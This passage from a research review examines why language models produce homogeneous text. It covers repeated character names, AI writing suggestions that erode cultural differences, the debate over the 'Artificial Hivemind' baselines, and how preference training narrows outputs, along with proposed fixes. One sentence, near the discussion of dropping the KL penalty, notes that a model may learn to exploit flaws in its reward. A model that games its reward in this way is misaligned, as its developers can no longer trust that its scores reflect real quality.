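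Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on original texts to predict the writer's age group, gender, politics and other traits, then applied them to the rewritten texts. The classifiers' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. For age group it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected by chance. This could mean that rewriting removed the differences between writers, but it could also mean that rewriting shifted everyone's style in the same direction. If a model made everyone sound 20 years older, the classifier would get many ages wrong even though the young and the old still wrote differently. The predictions did shift towards older and more Democratic writers. Training new classifiers on the rewritten texts could distinguish between the two explanations.

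### The same names in story after story

Characters' names are a simple way to measure range, since two names either match or don't. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German from 20 models. They measured the collision probability, the chance that two characters drawn at random share a name. Without countermeasures it averaged 7.3%, the same as if there were only about 14 names, all equally common. A model's most common name typically went to more than a fifth of its characters. "Elara", "Elias" and "Leo" were among the top five in all four languages. In French, "Leo" made up 16.6% of generated characters but 0.7% of births. That gap is very large, though birth registers are an imperfect baseline because novelists don't name characters the way parents name children.

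Asking the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Forbidding the 20 names each model used most reduced the collision probability to about 1.6%, but the models began to overuse other names. Gemma 3 27B, for example, named 44 characters "Hemlock". The share of names found in official registers also fell, from 43% to 9% in German.

The most effective method kept count of the names used across stories. The model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names to fill them. A program then chooses the set the model rates most probable among those without an overused name. This reduced collisions to 0.4%, and most of the drop came from asking for several sets, before any counting. The share of real names stayed fairly close to its original level. In a small blind test, three readers, one of whom co-wrote the study, preferred the new names to the originals in six of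 eight decided comparisons, too few to be conclusive. The variety of words in the stories hardly changed, so the method makes the names more varied but not the prose.

### Imitating a person or a dialect

A narrow default style would matter less if models could write in other styles on request. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) asked six models to imitate the writers of reviews. On a two-dimensional map of the texts, each model's imitations formed a separate cluster, so some of the model's own style remained whoever it imitated. Some models covered a wider area than others, but such maps distort distances, so area is a poor guide to stylistic range. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a test in which 12 models imitated authors from instructions, with results the researchers judged underwhelming. Reinhart and colleagues had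 also asked for the writer's own style and still got the excess nominalisations.

There is less evidence about non-standard language. Dhingra notes that dialects are underrepresented in training data. This is a reason to expect poor results, but it doesn't show how well a model writes a dialect when asked. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) cites studies in which models kept rigidly to standard spelling and spacing and stated what Korean writers would leave implicit. The best evidence on second-language English comes from an experiment in which Indian writers accepted a model's suggestions.

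### Writing with a model's suggestions

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for leave. Of the 118, 65 randomly chosen participants saw short completions from GPT-4o as they typed.

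The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the suggestions, an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Texts also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States. The significance tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treated thousands of pairs as independent, although each essay appears in many pairs.

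Agarwal and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the texts written with and without suggestions, which avoids the problem with the age predictions above. The classifiers identified which of the two countries a writer came from with 90.6% accuracy without suggestions and 83.5% with them. Some of that drop could reflect content rather than style, such as an Indian writer accepting "sushi" as a favourite food. But accuracy also fell for the emails, which contain few cultural references, from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would score about 55%. This is good evidence that a difference between groups shrank, although it rests on only 65 emails with suggestions and 53 without.

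Correcting second-language mistakes does not seem to explain the result, since grammatical errors fell by similar amounts in both countries. With the suggestions, the vocabulary within Indian writers' essays became more varied and reached the American level, which removed a difference between the two groups.

### Earlier experiments and a contrary result

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compares 300 essays by 38 experienced writers on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Both models supplied about a third of the text in the essays they assisted. The average overlap between the essays' main points was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the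 InstructGPT increase, about 8%, was statistically significant. The text that people typed themselves was as varied as when they wrote alone, so the loss of variety came from the text InstructGPT added.

In Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some had no help, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Readers rated stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories. But the stories in each aided group were also more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, a story's average similarity to the rest of its group was about 90.0 without help, 0.87 points higher in the one-idea group, and 0.72 points higher in the five-idea group. The paper reports these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided stories.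 Later papers sometimes quote those percentages as the increases in similarity, which were only about 1%. Because the help consisted of plot ideas, the result is better evidence about content than about style.

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, suspected that the stories converged because everyone received ideas from the same prompt. They generated 300 plots from ten invented personas and repeated the experiment with new writers, analysing 97 stories. Similarity fell by 0.49 points with one idea and 0.36 with up to five, but neither change was statistically significant. With so few stories, the lack of significance is weak evidence of no effect, but the 95% interval for one idea, roughly −1.4 to 0.5, excludes the earlier increase of 0.87. The varied ideas could plausibly explain the difference, but no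 group received the original, uniform ideas, so other differences between the two experiments could also explain it.

People can also undo some of the sameness themselves. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials, one with 200 people writing short stories and the other with 400 writing product pitches. Half had to use GPT-5 mini at least once but could otherwise use it as they liked, and half wrote without AI. In each half, some could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality.

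The model's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the texts people finally submitted, as measured with embeddings. Many of the drafted stories opened with "I woke up". Even after editing, texts written with AI help were significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 tests, which used seven embedding models, some chosen to capture style. The edited stories were almost no more alike in wording than the unaided ones, but their embeddings were still more similar, so rephrasing did not remove everything the drafts had in common.

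Among people who used AI, rewarding originality made the pitches significantly more varied on six of seven embedding measures but had no significant effect on the stories. People rewarded for originality kept less of the model's text. In their pitches, typically 67% of three-word sequences came from the model, compared with 87% for people rewarded for quality. Story writers who kept little of the model's text were about as varied as people who wrote alone. However, Jo and Raghavan did not assign how much text people kept, so those writers may have had more distinctive ideas to begin with. People with more AI experience tended to keep more of the model's text.

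## Are the answers of different models too alike? The problem of the baseline

If people who use the same language model end up with similar texts, using different models might restore some variety, but only if those models give different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from many companies give much the same answers to open-ended prompts. A reanalysis from September 2026 accepts most of the measurements but disputes what they mean, because the original study didn't measure how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be.

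### Similar answers from 25 models

Jiang and colleagues filtered real conversations with ChatGPT to find about 26,000 prompts that allow many good answers, and used 100 of them to compare models. Each of 25 models answered each prompt 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and with top-p sampling. The researchers then averaged the cosine similarity of the embeddings over all pairs of a model's answers to one prompt. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. (The other half of the paper is about how people and models rate such answers.)

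Some answers contained identical wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases, and two versions of Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

The best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted embeddings of the answers using principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces them to two dimensions while keeping as much of their spread as possible. They described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

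### Sharing a prompt makes texts similar

A similarity of 0.8 looks very high next to the study's baseline of 0.1 to 0.2, which comes from random pairs of answers, mostly to different prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is too easy to exceed. It compares, for example, an introduction to an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two sensible answers to the same prompt share a subject, a format and many words, so they will be far more alike than such a pair, whether people or models wrote them.

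A better baseline is the similarity of two answers that share a prompt but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such pairs in data from Jiang and colleagues, which contained answers from 43 of the original models. They searched once by grouping the answers' embeddings and once by having a language model, Claude Fable 5, name the main idea of each answer.

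| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different groups of embeddings (50 prompts) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to Claude (15 prompts) | 0.70 | 20% |

So two answers can have a similarity of 0.75 and still express different ideas. Some excess similarity remains, however. Jiang and colleagues used min-p sampling, which drops every token far less probable than the most probable one, and reported that 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8. That share is 1.9 times the one in the second row of the table and 3.1 times the one in the third.

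This ratio is only a rough guide. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2% as a share of pairs, but the chart they refer to seems to count prompts by their average similarity, which is a different quantity. The baseline could also be too high because it comes entirely from models. If they all write about a given subject in a similar style, that style raises the baseline and hides some of the sameness. Style has almost no effect on similarity when the subjects differ, since two answers to different prompts had a similarity of 0.111 if they came from the same model and 0.109 if they came from different models.

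However, the baseline leaves out pairs that share an idea, which any group of people would sometimes produce. Suppose 20% of different-idea pairs and 90% of same-idea pairs are above 0.8. If half the pairs in a group of human answers shared an idea, 55% of all pairs would be above 0.8. That is nearly three times the baseline, about the same excess as in the models' answers. The excess therefore can't show that models' answers are more alike than people's.

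Another of the original measurements has a similar problem. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model had its own distinctive answers, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

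### Counting the metaphors

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the claim about two clusters. A two-dimensional PCA plot keeps only 18 to 19% of the variation in the original answers about time, so it can easily make the answers look simpler than they are. Three clustering methods usually found more than two groups, though the number depended heavily on the settings.

Counting what each answer compares time to is more direct and needs no embeddings. The researchers collected 750 new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5 labelled nearly all of them, along with 2,150 of the original answers. Some answers contain several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

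| Time is compared to | New answers | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The second most common comparison in the new answers was a sculptor, at 18.4%, followed by many rarer ones, such as a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but correcting it does not make the answers look more varied. Most of the rarer comparisons came from five models that often replied with a list of metaphors to choose from, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in such lists. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, slightly below the 2 that an even split between two metaphors would give.

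Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this concentration. They think the tail matters because it shows that rarer metaphors already appear under an ordinary prompt, so a better prompt might bring out more of them. But they didn't test whether each model has such a tail, and the lists are a reason to doubt that every model does.

Time was also a favourable example for the original argument. The researchers chose 12 topics before collecting any answers, and time had the least variety within models and the third least when they pooled all the models' answers.

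The river is also an old human metaphor, which the reanalysis traces to Heraclitus. Models that use it constantly might be limited to one idea, or they might be repeating what most people would write. When the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington computer science school where Jiang is a doctoral student, announced the study's best paper award at the NeurIPS conference, it suggested that ten people might give ten different metaphors. Neither paper tested whether they would. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts online, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers and left the results out.

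### Whether a different prompt helps

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded from the min-p result that developers need to change how they train models. The reanalysis argues that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other methods, and that min-p may not increase variety in the first place. Schaeffer and two co-authors had earlier reexamined human ratings collected by min-p's developers and found no advantage for min-p over ordinary sampling.

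Schaeffer and colleagues then tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 12 topics and 15 models. One asked for an original metaphor without clichés, and another told the model to work out what most language models would write and do something else. All five made the embeddings more varied on most measures. The most effective rewording told the model it was a poet known for startling images. It nearly tripled a measure of how many dimensions the pooled answers spread over.

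The evidence about ideas is weaker. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude could classify. But the share of answers it could not classify rose from 20% to about 40%, which makes the 48% and 35% hard to compare. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The researchers also did not check whether the new metaphors were good.

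Models can also give the same answer when asked for something unusual. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, and durian and rambutan made up 78% of the replies. Still, the models named 12 different fruits, compared with four when the prompt was just "Name a fruit".

Showing a model its earlier answers seems to work better. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, kept the previous answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro then produced about as many distinct answers as a group of eight people. Paraphrasing the prompt, or telling the model to give novel answers, hardly helped. Showing earlier answers is useful to someone who wants ten ideas, but it doesn't make the answers different users get less alike, since each still starts with the model's usual first answer.

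In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues now describe the two clusters as "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", say that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline", and call methods that work without retraining "an important part of the solution". They thereby concede much of the criticism, although the similarity figures are unchanged.

### Comparisons with people

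Other studies have human answers to compare with. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to filling the gap in the original experiment, because it used the same embedding model and similar sampling settings. In this study, 23 open-weight models answered 390 prompts in 13 languages. The prompts came from a public collection in which volunteers had written roughly three answers to each.

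Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. In one test, the people and models listed creative uses for objects such as a fork. In another, they wrote a chain of associated words, and in the third, they wrote ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

Parikh avoided embeddings by asking for one-word answers, which either match or don't. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first answers US undergraduates gave in a survey around 2004.

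All three studies can compare different models with different people, which is the fairest way to find out whether models are unusually alike.

| Study | Measure | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davey and colleagues | Average similarity of answers to a prompt | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Wenger and Kenett | Average distance between lists of uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Parikh | Average share of the most common answer, one vote each | 75% | 34% |

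In each row, the models are more alike than the people. The first row also suggests how much of the original result came from the shared prompt. Similarity is more than 0.5 higher for different people answering one prompt than for random pairs, and only another 0.09 higher for models. This comparison is approximate because the two baselines come from different sets of prompts. A small difference in cosine similarity can also reflect a large difference in ideas, since even answers with different ideas usually have a similarity of about 0.7.

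There are also reasons to be cautious about the 0.09. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and longer answers may look more alike. Davey and colleagues checked for this by cutting every answer to 500 characters, which barely reduced the gap between repeated answers from one model and answers from different people. They did not repeat the check for pairs of different models. In Basque, the human answers were instead more alike than those of different models. The models translated poorly into Basque, and across the other languages the gap also tended to be larger where a model's translations were better.

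Wenger and Kenett tested fewer models but controlled better for form. Their models scored about as well as people for the originality of individual answers, so dull answers alone don't explain the low variety. The distance between full lists of answers was 0.459 for models and 0.738 for people. When the researchers kept only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 and 0.850. This gap is about half the original, so the length and phrasing of the answers may explain part of the difference, but a clear difference remains. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible raised the distance between their full lists to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Oddly, telling them to be generic and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492.

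These seven models date from 2024 or earlier, but Parikh's panel includes GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the sameness persists in newer models. In 18 of the 20 categories, the most common answer had a larger share among models than among students. Only 31% of the students named an oak first. Models also rarely gave some common human answers. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of students but appeared in only three of 828 model answers.

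The clearest exception was "Name a country". Two thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models mostly chose other countries, such as Japan, France and Canada. People who share much of their background, as students at US universities do, can therefore be more uniform than models. Parikh also notes that the students listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave only one. The gap between 75% and 34% is large, though, and this difference in procedure seems unlikely to explain most of it.

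*NoveltyBench* instead compares one model with a group of people. Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. By this standard, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct answers in ten attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. When the researchers asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in the paper, while eight people named eight different cars. Those eight had helped write the paper and presumably knew what it was about, which may have encouraged variety, but they all worked or studied at one institution, which probably reduced it.

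Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked ten times would probably name the same car each time, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o repeats itself more than a person does. Comparing one model with several people still matters because many people ask the same model, and Davey and colleagues defend their own comparison for the same reason.

### What a sound test would contain

A sound test needs answers that people certainly wrote themselves. Wenger and Kenett recruited people online, removed suspected bots and checked the results against answers that earlier researchers had collected in person before language models were common. But public answers from that time may be in the models' training data. New answers written under supervision would avoid both problems but would cost more. Researchers should also specify which population they are comparing the models with, as the students'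 answers about countries show.

The people and the models should get the same prompts and the same instructions about length. Researchers should choose the prompts before they see any answers, and include a broad sample of what users ask for. Requests like "Name a tree" are easy to score, but they invite the most typical example and reveal little about how much answers vary when users ask for advice or stories.

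Comparing one answer from each of many people with one from each of many models would show whether models' answers are more alike than people's. To find out whether a model repeats itself more than a person does, some of the people would have to answer the same prompt several times, with enough time in between to forget what they wrote. The effect of similar answers on society also depends on how many people use each model, so estimates of that effect should give popular models more weight.

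Human judges should decide whether a sample of answers contains the same ideas, and researchers should use an automatic measure only if it agrees with the judges. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 such judgements, but on 100 new pairs it agreed with people only 79% of the time according to the paper's main text, and 71% according to its appendix. The test should report the share of the most common idea as well as the average similarity, because a sample with one dominant idea and a few rare ones can have the same average as a sample of many mild variations. It also has to exclude incoherent answers, which sometimes made the smallest models in the multilingual study look varied in languages such as Japanese.

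For the metaphor about time, the most useful missing number is the share of people who would write about a river. If it is around 80%, the models are no more repetitive than people on that prompt. If it is closer to the 31% who named an oak, the models almost always give an answer that is common, but not dominant, among people.

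## How training narrows the range of answers, and what widens it

Different companies train their models in similar ways, which may help explain why so many models compare time to a river. Preference training can narrow a model's answers even when it works as intended, because the formula developers use often reaches its best value when one answer dominates.

### The best result of preference training can be a narrow one

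A developer who trains a generator on rewards usually adds a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ stands for the starting model's probabilities, π for those of the generator in training, and β for the strength of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the probabilities that maximise this quantity:

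π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

R(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the first formula turns it into β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π\*). Since Z doesn't depend on π, the value is highest when the KL divergence is 0, so π equals π\*.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first earns 0.1 more reward, and β is 0.05. This small difference in reward multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. The first answer's probability rises to about 0.92, and the second's falls to about 0.08.

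GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that differences in reward have an exponential effect on the probabilities. At a β of 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, the factor above would be e¹⁰⁰. They also show that answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio whatever β is. If a model initially produces one valid proof nine times as often as another and a checker accepts both, the ratio stays at nine to one however weak the penalty is.

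*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because no answer's probability falls to exactly zero. The reason given is true, but with a β of 0.001 the second answer in the example would have a probability below 10⁻⁴³, so no user would ever see it.

A model that can't reproduce the ideal probabilities may lose even more variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why, using a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. Suppose training can reach only two generators. One gives valid answers 98% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the starting model. The other is much narrower, with 99% valid answers and a divergence of 4. The narrower one's average reward is 0.01 higher and its penalty is 3β larger, where β is the weight on the KL divergence, so training favors it whenever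 β is below about 0.0033.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrowing to this second stage, in which the model concentrates on some likely parts of the target and neglects others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that the target itself is already narrow, and that reversing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't reliably widen it. Both can be right, since a model may cover only part of an already narrow target.

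### People prefer familiar text

The rewards can favour common answers too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators like text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They treat the reward as the answer's true quality plus α ln π₀(y), where α is the strength of the bias. With this reward, the optimum becomes

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

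If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Two equally good answers with starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then end up at about 0.69 and 0.31, the same change as applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers. A stronger bias or a weaker penalty sharpens the probabilities further.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, where both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each ±0.07. These values can't be used directly in the formula above, because the researchers calculated them from the average probability per token, not the probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so part of the "bias"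 may be a sensible preference for better writing.

Skobelev and colleagues note that more ratings would not remove such a preference, because even a perfect estimate of what annotators like would include it. Averaging the ratings of people who disagree can narrow the range of answers further.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, published copies of their models from each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters, to find out when variety disappears. They compared the base model with three lines of models trained from it:

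- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples from only two other models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by the same two further stages.
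- **RL-Zero** models, of which there are six, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The table shows how the average cosine distance between the final answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
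|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO can thus have very different effects. It removed little variety from the Think models, probably because fine-tuning had left little to remove. The Instruct line began with that narrowed model, so its fine-tuning must have restored some variety before DPO reduced it again. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that this recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. This agrees with the survey experiments of Skobelev and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on human answers could also increase variety. The broader data may explain the recovery, but the two lines differ in other ways, and nobody varied only the number of sources.

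RL-Zero's 93% is a weak argument for skipping the first two stages, because these models solved only 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt. The base model solved 56%, and the finished Think model solved 93%. The RL-Zero models probably kept their variety in part because training had changed them so little.

The answers often became more varied in vocabulary even as they grew closer in meaning. In stories, a measure of how many different word sequences the answers used rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score, an effective number of different texts, fell from 6.9 to 2.6 out of a possible 16. Vocabulary became more varied on 10 of the 15 tasks, and four of the five exceptions were in mathematics or programming.

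The stories also got better, at least according to an LLM judge, which preferred the finished Think model's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

On a set of prompts about contested topics, the distance in meaning between answers fell by 78% in the Think line. The range of viewpoints didn't necessarily shrink as much, since texts with opposite conclusions can have similar embeddings. Another measure, which is above 1 when contradiction between answers outweighs agreement, fell only from 1.09 to 1.04 for the Think model and to 0.95 for the Instruct model. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the remaining contradictions are real differences of opinion or inconsistency.

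### Removed errors and lost correct answers

Losing variety is good if the lost answers were wrong. To separate this from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distances again with wrong answers excluded, on six tasks where a program can check the result.

On the school mathematics problems, the average distance between all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the finished Think model, a drop of 0.121. Between correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. So about 70% of the loss in variety remained when only correct answers were counted. For the finished Think and Instruct models, this share is 60 to 71% across three mathematics tasks, over 90% for following instructions about format, and 62 to 65% for MBPP, a set of short programming problems. On HumanEval, another programming test, it is about 10% for the Instruct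 model, but the base model solved few of those problems, so that figure depends on a small number of correct programs. The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares for most tasks, and its 38% for MBPP is inconsistent with its own table of scores.

The narrowing also reduces the benefit of asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, a method that often improves accuracy. With 16 answers, it raised the base model's accuracy on the school problems from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model had little room to improve, and its answers were nearly all alike. On questions designed to test popular misconceptions, the most common answer was less accurate than a single attempt for all the models.

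### Changing the reward

If the formula favours narrow results, a developer can change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give every sufficiently good but rare answer a bonus that cancels its low starting probability:

bonus = β × ln(π₀(common good answer) / π₀(rare good answer))

When the two valid proofs start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and β is 0.05, a bonus of about 0.11 brings both to 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety without loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules. But the developer has to decide which answers are good enough, and any bad answer that passes gets an equal share too. Equal shares also may not match how often people would give each answer.

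Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the loss to the way learning proceeds. In their simplified model, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of answers i and j changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and earn a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the rate is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The more common answer pulls further ahead although it is no better.

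Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which seems too strong. If every answer earned the same reward, a would be 0 for all of them and nothing would change. A KL penalty should also limit the effect, since the optimum under it keeps the starting ratio between equally good answers. Even without a penalty, the RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, so collapse may be slow in practice.

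The proposed remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each answer's reward by its share of the current batch. If 12 of 16 samples give answer A, four give answer B, and both deserve a reward of 1, each A gets a scaled reward of 1.33 and each B gets 4, so the two answers receive the same total reward. In the simplified model, the final probabilities are proportional to the original rewards, so answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would end up with probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.47.

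They tested the method on puzzles with a known set of valid solutions. The table shows the percentage of those solutions each trained model found.

| Puzzle | Standard training | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causes that explain some data | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| 3D shapes that fit a view from above | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Logical rules for interactions between genes | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These are large gains, but the method is sensitive to its settings. On the first puzzle, the figure ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on batch size and the limit on very large rewards. The method also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. If all 16 samples are stories with different wording, each has a share of one sixteenth and the scaling changes nothing, even if they all have the same plot. A developer would first have to group the stories by meaning.

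Other methods reward variety more directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which selects rare but high-quality answers as training examples, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. The result depends on how the developer measures novelty. The Olmo 3 results suggest that a bonus for unusual wording could easily produce more varied sentences about the same idea. Some developers instead weaken or drop the KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026) warns that this often makes training unstable, and that the model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward or may get fewer answers right on the first attempt.

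### Training on many answers to the same task

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) changes the training data. The researchers collected more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, such as one person's answers to a survey, poems in a given form or draws from a random distribution. Each training example contains a task description followed by several outputs in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs, in one pass through the data.

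The model predicts the first output from the description alone, which doesn't determine which valid output comes next. Its average error is smallest when its probabilities match how often each output occurs. It can also use earlier outputs to predict later ones. For example, if someone's first three survey answers are conservative, the fourth probably will be as well.

Ordinary instruction training often damaged this ability to adapt. In 76 comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, the tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 and more accurate in only seven. One task was to predict a person's answers to the World Values Survey from their other answers. The base version of Gemma 3 12B was right 42.1% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 40.4%. The average prediction error, which is higher when a model is confidently wrong, differed much more,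 at 1.50 for the base version and 4.10 for the instruction-tuned one. With Spectrum Tuning, accuracy was 42.6% and the error was 1.36.

On multiple-choice tasks from sources not in the training data, Spectrum Tuning reduced this error relative to the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy was about the same in ten, better in three and worse in two. Predictions of free text were mostly no better than the base model's. So the method repairs much of the damage from instruction training but improves less on the base model. It also requires data with many outputs for each task, and the resulting models are designed to take a task description and examples instead of an ordinary conversation.

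### Prompts that bring out more answers

Users who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee together with their probabilities. They argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a range of jokes if the user asks for a range, but a well-worn joke if the user asks for only one.

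In creative writing, this made the texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as asking for one text at a time did. Thirty people per task also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five at once. Asking for probabilities too seems to matter more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it helped little on simple questions with many answers. With GPT-4o, 100 answers covered 92.8% of the possible ones when the prompt asked for all the answers, and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

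Asking for five texts takes more computation than asking for one, and can lower quality. An LLM judge gave lower scores to texts from the basic version of verbalized sampling, although the drop was smaller for larger models. With larger models, more elaborate versions, such as one that first asks the model to think step by step, improved quality.

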